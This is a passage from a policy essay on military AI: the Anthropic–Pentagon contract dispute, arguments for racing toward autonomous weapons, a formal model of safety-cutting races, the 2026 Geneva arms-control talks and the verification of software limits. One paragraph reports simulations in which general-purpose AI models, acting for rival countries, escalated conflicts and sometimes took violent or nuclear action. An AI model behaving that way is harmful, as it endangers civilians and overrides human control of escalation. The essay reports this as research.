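Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". He had a point about the wording, but OpenAI was a rival that had just announced a deal with the customer his company had lost.

Harris and Cho report that by May 2026 the Pentagon had also agreed to use AI from Google, xAI and six other technology companies on classified systems. The full contracts are not public, but they probably include the clause on lawful use, because Hegseth had ordered officials to put it in all of them. He told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised the company's concerns.

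Competition between AI companies weakens any one company's refusal, as it did when Google left Maven. Limits would be harder to avoid if all the leading developers insisted on them. Some of their employees seem to want that, since a group from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

### Elected governments and private vetoes

The principle behind the Pentagon's case is sound, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. If Amodei can forbid autonomous weapons because he thinks they are unsafe, another executive could forbid the defence of an ally because it might hurt sales. Musk's decision about Crimea may have been wise, but no Ukrainian or American voter had given him the power to make it. The D.C. Circuit made the point in constitutional terms when it held that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to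 balance the risks.

The principle applies most strongly to a company that sells a product and then tries to control it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) criticises Lin for overlooking the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses, but accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Anthropic stated its conditions openly and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and a government that can buy the same kind of product elsewhere still controls its army.

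The argument for elected control also supports Congress more than it supports Hegseth. Congress has not voted to let general AI models choose targets. Hegseth adopted the "any lawful use" clause in a memo, and the public learned what it meant for Claude because Anthropic objected. The lawsuits then put emails, draft contract terms and the Pentagon's risk assessment on the public record. If Anthropic had quietly agreed, legislators would have had much less to ask about. The Coons-Reed bill, introduced three months after the designations, addresses both uses that Anthropic refused.

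A company's refusal to allow some military uses is an unreliable way to inform the public. It depends on a few managers, who may have commercial reasons for what they say, and it works only if they are prepared to lose the contract. Google's managers changed their minds about weapons, and Anthropic's could too.

### What "all lawful uses" leaves open

How much the phrase limits military use depends on what the law forbids. Suppose the army replaced Lapwing's recognition model with a general AI model and let it choose targets after losing its radio link. The law of war sets no maximum error rate, no American statute requires a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can waive its senior review. Military lawyers could therefore approve the new Lapwing, and the clause would oblige the supplier to accept their decision even if its engineers thought the model would attack tractors.

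Surveillance raises a similar problem. American agencies can buy some data about people's movements and habits from commercial brokers without a warrant. A general-purpose AI model could combine these records into profiles of everyone in a city, a job that would once have taken thousands of analysts. Each purchase might be legal even though legislators never considered that the data could be combined this way.

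The clause also leaves the Pentagon to judge its own conduct, because its lawyers decide what is lawful. A supplier that cannot see how officers use its model cannot tell if the lawyers are wrong. Anthropic's two limits had the same weakness, although they would have given a whistleblower a clear rule to cite.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons operating without human involvement. If that was true, accepting Anthropic's limits would have constrained the Pentagon little at the time. It was evidently defending the principle that suppliers do not set the rules, which is reasonable if the government has rules of its own.

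Congress could resolve much of the dispute by writing limits on both uses into law. For every supplier, "all lawful uses" would then exclude whatever Congress had forbidden, and no company would need a veto. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. The Coons-Reed bill would restrict both uses, though its rule on weapons is vague.

Congress could also require the Pentagon to report any developer's warning that its product is not reliable enough for a planned use. The warning alone would not stop the project, since a developer may be too cautious or may want a better price. But officials who disagreed with the warning would have to show legislators their own test results.

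## The case for racing and the attempt to bind rivals

The strongest supporters of autonomous weapons think the United States has little time to wait for test results. They expect rivals to build such weapons whatever the United States does, and they think waiting for proof of control would put American soldiers at greater risk.

### What the advocates argue

Pete Hegseth made this argument official policy on 9 January 2026. In an AI strategy issued by the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's newer name, he told its leaders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that they had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means whether an AI system does what people intend. An official who applied Hegseth's sentence to every weapon would be setting the harm of going without each one so high in the threshold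 formula that none would need evidence of control.

The strategy covers all military AI, including office software, where a few mistakes may be acceptable in exchange for speed. But Hegseth also listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. He created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not found in a statute, which as worded appears to include much of Directive 3000.09. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to repeat old tests. Officials must report every month on how fast they deploy AI, but the public text includes no comparable measure of accidents.

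Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, made a developer's case for racing in an April 2025 TED talk, *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III*. "If the United States doesn't lead in this space, authoritarian regimes will," he said, adding that those regimes would not share American ethical concerns. He imagined a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which the United States ran out of precision weapons in eight days. He argued that only AI would let the United States match China's numbers without sending millions of people to fight. He also argued that strength would prevent the war, because countries fight only when they disagree about who would win.

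Luckey also rejected the idea that keeping machines out of lethal decisions is the moral choice. A simple mine cannot tell a school bus from Russian armour, and he saw no virtue in withholding software that would let it do so. Palantir's leaders made a similar case in a statement reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*, writing that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about AI weapons.

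Both companies sell what they recommend. That is a reason to check their claims, but some of the claims are right.

### What is known about China and Russia

Rivals are building uncrewed weapons. China displayed combat drones, robotic vehicles and large underwater craft at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, but a parade doesn't show whether a drone can choose its own target or how often it chooses correctly. Luckey's figures on China cover its ships, troops and missiles. They support his fear of being outnumbered but are not evidence that China leads in autonomous weapons.

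There is more evidence about Russia, because Ukraine recovers Russian drones. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could search for and select targets by itself. The killing of three civilians in July 2026, reportedly by a Russian drone that no human was controlling, suggests that Russia will use such weapons before they are reliable. But the evidence is disputed, and in November 2026 experts still saw no proof that anyone had used fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

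Russia has long held that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons, but China said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop, that killed indiscriminately and that learned by themselves, so the ban would have barely constrained it.

Rivals will probably build autonomous weapons whatever America does, but that doesn't mean America has to build the same weapons or skip the same tests. Governments have also overestimated rivals before. In 1960 many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs soon showed that it had only a handful.

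### What jamming requires

The best evidence for autonomy comes from Ukraine. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, reports that small drones flown by hand hit their targets about 10 to 20% of the time. Jamming and unskilled pilots caused many of the failures. With software that steers the last part of the flight, the rate rose to about 70 to 80%. Units that had needed eight or nine drones for a target often needed one or two, and some operators learned the autonomous functions in half an hour.

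CSIS found that people still chose whom to attack, so these gains didn't require machines to make that decision. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a Ukrainian module, the TFL-1, that takes over guidance if the radio link fails after a person has picked the target. That makes the drone semi-autonomous. By 2026 such guidance had spread from short-range drones to larger ones that strike far behind the front, according to Trench Art, a publication that covers the war.

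Militaries can also get around jamming while keeping a person in control. According to The Strategist, an Australian security site, Russia was the first to use drones controlled through fibre-optic cables at scale, and it has built networks in which nearby drones relay one another's signals. A cable cannot be jammed, but it limits range and can snag or break.

The argument from jamming for weapons that select their own targets is strong only when the target is moving, far away and out of sight at launch. Enemy ships in the western Pacific fit those conditions better than tanks near a village do. In War on the Rocks, Horowitz calls autonomous weapons increasingly critical for a war there without reliable communications. Warships are also easier to recognise than fighters in a town, and the open sea has fewer civilians. A government could therefore accept the argument from jamming for an anti-ship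 missile and reject it for Lapwing.

### When speed matters

Kasapoğlu, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, writes that the war in Ukraine has become a battle "fought at machine speed". How much a human decision slows an army down depends on the rest of the attack.

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 700 metres per second. The crew has about 29 seconds to respond, and spending ten of them on approval could sink the ship. Now suppose an army takes 20 minutes to find a tank and its drone takes ten minutes to reach it. An officer who spends two minutes checking the target lengthens the attack from 30 minutes to 32.

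Requiring human approval can limit how many attacks an army launches. Twenty officers who each need two minutes per target can approve 600 attacks an hour. To launch 5,000 drones in that hour, an army would need many more officers, less checking or weapons that decide for themselves. Luckey makes this point when he says a large war can't be fought with one person per machine. But each approval also gives an officer a chance to notice that a target is a school.

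The claim that faster forces win has less support than its advocates imply. Just Security's *Is AI the Right Sword for Democracy?* objected that companies offered little hard evidence for it, and that an enemy might defeat AI with jammers or clever camouflage instead of better AI. The essay is now partly out of date, because guided drones have since proved effective in Ukraine. It also argued that a weapon that can surprise the enemy with tactics no human would think of is harder for its own side to predict, and that objection has held up better.

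Luckey's theory of deterrence has a similar problem. A rival can count missiles and ships by satellite, but it cannot see how well a drone's software finds targets. If wars begin when countries disagree about who would win, weapons whose strength is hidden in software might make that disagreement more likely. A country could reduce the disagreement by demonstrating its drones, but that would also show the enemy what it has to defeat.

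Speed also leaves leaders less time to stop a mistake. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe simulations in which five general-purpose AI models made decisions for rival countries. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally took violent or nuclear action. Those models are now old, and nobody has put one in charge of a country's forces. A more realistic risk is escalation between two fleets of fast weapons that each treat the other's defensive fire as an attack.

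### Machines that spare civilians

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons. His paper *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, partly funded by the US Army, points out that soldiers commit atrocities out of fear, revenge and frustration, none of which a robot needs to have. A robot could also have better sensors and combine information faster. If it worked alongside soldiers, it could record their crimes, and its presence might discourage them.

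His most interesting argument is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier who is unsure whether someone is armed may shoot first, because waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait, and if the person turns out to be an enemy, the army loses at most a machine.

But somebody has to build that patience in and accept its drawbacks. With its usual settings, Lapwing flags 95 tanks and 198 other objects. Suppose engineers make it hold fire unless it rates a target as almost certain to be a tank, and it then flags 60 tanks and six other objects. The strict settings would spare nearly everyone whom the usual ones endanger, but the army would find over a third fewer tanks. Arkin shows that an army could use expendable machines to protect civilians, but a commander who was losing a battle might ask for the usual settings back.

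Arkin expected robots to eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers in narrow situations, but "not soon and not easily". He opposed an immediate ban as premature and probably unenforceable, yet he supported a moratorium until the weapons met international standards. He wanted evidence first, so advocates of racing who cite him cannot claim the humanitarian advantage he describes for a weapon that nobody has compared with human soldiers.

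### What delay costs soldiers

Luckey calls it a betrayal to deny soldiers technology that could make them safer. This argument is strongest for Ukraine, which has far fewer soldiers than Russia. CSIS describes replacing Ukrainian soldiers with machines as an existential necessity. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. People operated all the machines remotely, so the attack shows how uncrewed weapons save soldiers but isn't evidence that autonomous weapons do.

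A calculation can show when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a new drone would save five soldiers a month in a war, and a final trial would take three months. Suppose also that the drone has a one-in-four chance of a hidden fault that only the trial would find, and that in a war the fault would kill 40 people, soldiers and civilians together. If an army already at war waited for the trial, 15 soldiers would die whom the drone could have saved, while the trial would save ten people on average, so the army should field the drone now and keep testing.

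The answer is different for a country at peace. If the chance of war is 4% a year, the chance of a war starting during the trial is about 1%, so the delay leads to at most 0.15 additional deaths on average. The fault would last much longer than the delay. The chance of a war over ten years of service is roughly one in three, so the trial saves more than three lives on average.

Hegseth's strategy tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". In this example, they would skip the trial when it was easiest to run, and so discover the fault only when it would do the most harm. The instruction makes more sense for a weapon that troops need this month, such as an interceptor for a base under attack.

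### Whether review causes the delay

Oversight can lead to deaths only if it delays weapons. No weapon is publicly known to have been delayed by the senior review under Directive 3000.09. The misunderstandings that Horowitz describes may have discouraged officers from proposing some weapons, a kind of delay that leaves no record.

Other causes of delay are easier to find. In 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years under its Replicator initiative. By August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Press reports attributed the shortfall to high costs, slow production, unreliable systems and the difficulty of finding software to control many kinds of drone together, none of which a waiver would have fixed.

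Luckey boasts that Anduril took Roadrunner, a reusable interceptor, from a sketch to proven use in combat in under 24 months. The directive was in force at the time, so the example shows that the rules allowed fast development. It is weak evidence of how fast the senior review is, because supervised interceptors that defend bases can skip it.

### Weapons that arrive before they work

A country gains little by being first to field a weapon that fails. The US Navy entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which it had rarely tested with live warheads because torpedoes were expensive. The torpedo ran about ten feet too deep, so it often passed under its target. Its magnetic trigger, so secret that few crews had been allowed to study it, went off early or not at all. The backup trigger often broke on a direct hit. In July 1943 the submarine Tinosa repeatedly hit a stationary Japanese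 tanker with torpedoes that did not explode. The Navy took nearly two years of war to correct all three faults, partly because each fault hid the next and the Navy's weapons bureau blamed the crews.

Ukraine's early drones are a fair counterexample. They missed at least four times in five but were still useful, because they were cheap and the pilot could send another. Whether an unreliable weapon is useful depends on how it fails. A miss wastes a few hundred dollars, and an army can learn from it and improve the next drone. But if a drone attacks the wrong vehicle, it may kill a family or its own side's soldiers, and commanders may then stop using it. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders put the Patriot launchers on standby, so the fault also weakened their own air defence.

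Armies could therefore move quickly with weapons whose failures do little harm, and keep the slow tests for those whose failures kill the wrong people. Hegseth does not make this distinction in his slogan.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Competition can push each side to cut careful testing, even if everyone would be better off keeping it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem, though for a race to build the first very powerful AI, not a weapon.

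Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

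In one example, two equally matched teams race with µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with complete safety, so each has a 50% chance of winning. One considers cutting its safety by 0.01.

- The cut raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. Winning is worth s, which is 1, so it gains 0.01.
- The cut also adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster if it wins, which happens half the time. That costs 0.005.

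The cut pays, so the team makes it, and its rival does the same. They keep cutting until the gain, 0.01 × s, has fallen to 0.005. That happens at **s = 0.5**. More generally, with n teams, safety settles at

**s = µ/(en)**,

or at 1 if this comes to more than 1. The race ends in disaster half the time, and the teams are still equally likely to win. Each can expect 0.25, when both would have had 0.5 if they had stayed safe.

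The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster for other cases:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, less hostile (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, capability matters more (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

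More teams usually make the race more dangerous. But if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. Less hostility between teams always reduces the risk. Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to win, and two teams that know they are close will both neglect safety. A team that learns it is far ahead can be more careful, which is why complete information is sometimes safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

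An arms race differs from this model in ways that make cutting corners less attractive. It has no fixed end, so the side that fields a drone second can still catch up. Safety testing can also improve performance, because the trials that reveal a danger to farmers may reveal why a drone misses tanks.

In the model, a disaster hurts every team equally, but a faulty drone may mostly hurt villagers in a third country, so a government that ignored their deaths would have even less reason to be careful. Governments also act on what they believe about rivals, which may be wrong. The missile scare of 1960, for example, came from too little information.

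The model is most useful as a warning about official language. Hegseth cannot change how capable China is, but when he tells his department, in a strategy that China's leaders can also read, that it is in a race and that speed wins, he encourages the behaviour that makes the race dangerous.

The model also shows why promises are fragile. In the two-team example with µ = 1 and e = 1, suppose both sides agree on complete safety and one secretly cheats. The cheater does best by cutting safety to about 0.82, which raises its expected result only from 0.5 to 0.54 but lowers the honest side's from 0.5 to 0.33. So even a country with no great wish to cheat may refuse a fair agreement for fear that the other side will cheat, and it will want some way to check.

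### Geneva, November 2026

Most governments want binding limits. In October 2026, 163 states backed a United Nations committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that had said by August they were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft, including 66 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Before the CCW review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening those negotiations.

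Russia led the opposition. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates got round the veto by talking informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

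States did not divide as neatly as campaigners sometimes suggest. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian account of reporting by The Guardian, says more than 100 states wanted a new law. It lists China, Iran and Ukraine as supporting or open to a new protocol, and France and Germany as preferring a non-binding agreement. IBTimes UK had listed France and Germany among at least 50 countries demanding a strict timetable for binding rules. Their position was probably in between. Stanciuc reports that France wanted a hybrid with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany backed an "international instrument" that need not be a protocol.

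China's openness to a treaty complicates the case for racing, since advocates cite China as the main reason restraint is impossible. But China may risk little by being open to one, because it can expect Russia and the United States to block it, and its past definition of autonomous weapons would exempt nearly everything. American negotiators could test this by asking China which of its own weapons it thinks a protocol would forbid. According to Antena 3, the United States said that Xi Jinping and Donald Trump had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that same week.

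The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The group of experts will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible.

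This is a small advance, because the experts now have to write the instrument itself. Previously they only had to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). But the UN General Assembly had asked states to finish those elements "with a view to future negotiations", and the conference did not agree to negotiate. The 2021 review conference ended similarly. A majority wanted curbs, the United States and Russia opposed them, and delegates settled for a vague statement, according to The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*.

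### Consensus, or a treaty without the rivals

Because the CCW works by consensus, any one country can block a decision. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that this tends to produce weak agreements, limited to what every country will accept. The rule's merit is that a protocol adopted under it would have the consent of Russia, China and the United States, the countries whose weapons matter most in a race. In 1995 the parties agreed to ban blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. They have not agreed to restrict another kind of weapon in the about 30 years since, although a 2003 protocol deals with clearing unexploded ordnance.

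States that are tired of waiting can negotiate a treaty elsewhere. They did so for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and in 2017 the General Assembly's members voted by majority to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. With 163 votes for negotiations, supporters could probably start the same process for autonomous weapons.

Such a treaty can influence countries that stay out. The last American maker of cluster bombs stopped production in 2016, citing the political climate, although the United States had never joined the ban. But this pressure weakens in a crisis. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. Fear of Russia, which belongs to neither the cluster munitions treaty nor the landmine treaty, led Lithuania to leave the first in 2025. It also led Lithuania, Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland to start leaving the second that year.

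A treaty without the main rivals would therefore do little to address Hegseth's or Luckey's main worry. It could still protect people from its members' weapons and make it harder for companies in member countries to sell drones to criminals and militias, who could find cheap autonomous drones very useful.

### Why software limits are hard to check

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, compare AI with nuclear weapons. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. The physical difference was hard to fake, and American and Soviet experts could agree on the readings.

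Software offers nothing comparable. Suppose two countries agree that a person must approve every attack by a drone like Lapwing. An inspector could confirm that one drone waits for approval, but its owner could load a version that doesn't the next day. A digital fingerprint could prove that the inspected drone runs the declared program, but not that a thousand drones in another warehouse do. The inspector might also need to read the program, which would reveal how to deceive the drone. Researchers cannot yet look inside an AI model and show conclusively what it will do.

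A ban that nobody can check may leave the honest side exposed. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a huge secret weapons programme.

Some limits are easier to check. Inspectors can count launchers, measure warheads and estimate how far a drone can fly. A treaty could ban small drones designed to hunt people, or keep certain weapons away from a border, though a hobby drone carrying a grenade would fall outside most definitions of such weapons. After an attack, investigators could ask for the weapon's logs, but only its owner would know if they were complete.

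Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for full arms control and recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of limits. A good precedent is the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from provoking accidents at sea. Neither country gave up any ships, and each could see whether the other kept its distance. A similar agreement might require countries to give notice of large drone exercises, keep autonomous weapons away from each other's crewed ships, and use a hotline when one malfunctions.

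The difficulty of verification matters less for rules that a country would want to follow even if its rivals didn't. The United States needs to trust China before it gives up a useful weapon, but it can test whether its own drones attack civilian vehicles such as tractors without any other country's agreement.

### Fast and proven

Coons and Reed take this middle position. In the one-page summary of their bill, they accept, without giving evidence, that China and Russia are speeding up. But unlike Hegseth, they argue that human oversight is "not a brake on adoption". Their bill would require that operators be able to override an AI system until it is about as reliable as crewed systems.

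In many cases they are probably right, because testing takes less time if a government pays for more of it. At ten flights a day, one range would take 300 days to complete the 3,000 clean flights that Lapwing needs. Ten ranges would take 30 days, and testing in different places would make the results more convincing. Engineers can also test early versions while the factory is being built, and field a weapon first where its failures would do least harm, such as over open sea.

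All this requires test ranges, testers and money, but the Pentagon wants to shrink its test office. A government that wanted to field drones quickly and prove that they can be controlled would expand its testing staff as quickly as its drone fleet.

The middle position is weakest when speed and care conflict. Suppose war looks likely within weeks, Lapwing has completed 400 of its 3,000 flights, and it has attacked one tractor. It is then too late for more ranges to help. Hegseth's strategy clearly favors sending Lapwing, while a strict burden of proof would rule that out. Coons and Reed say that speed "must be matched with care", but their summary doesn't say which should give way, and their bill leaves that choice to a single under secretary.
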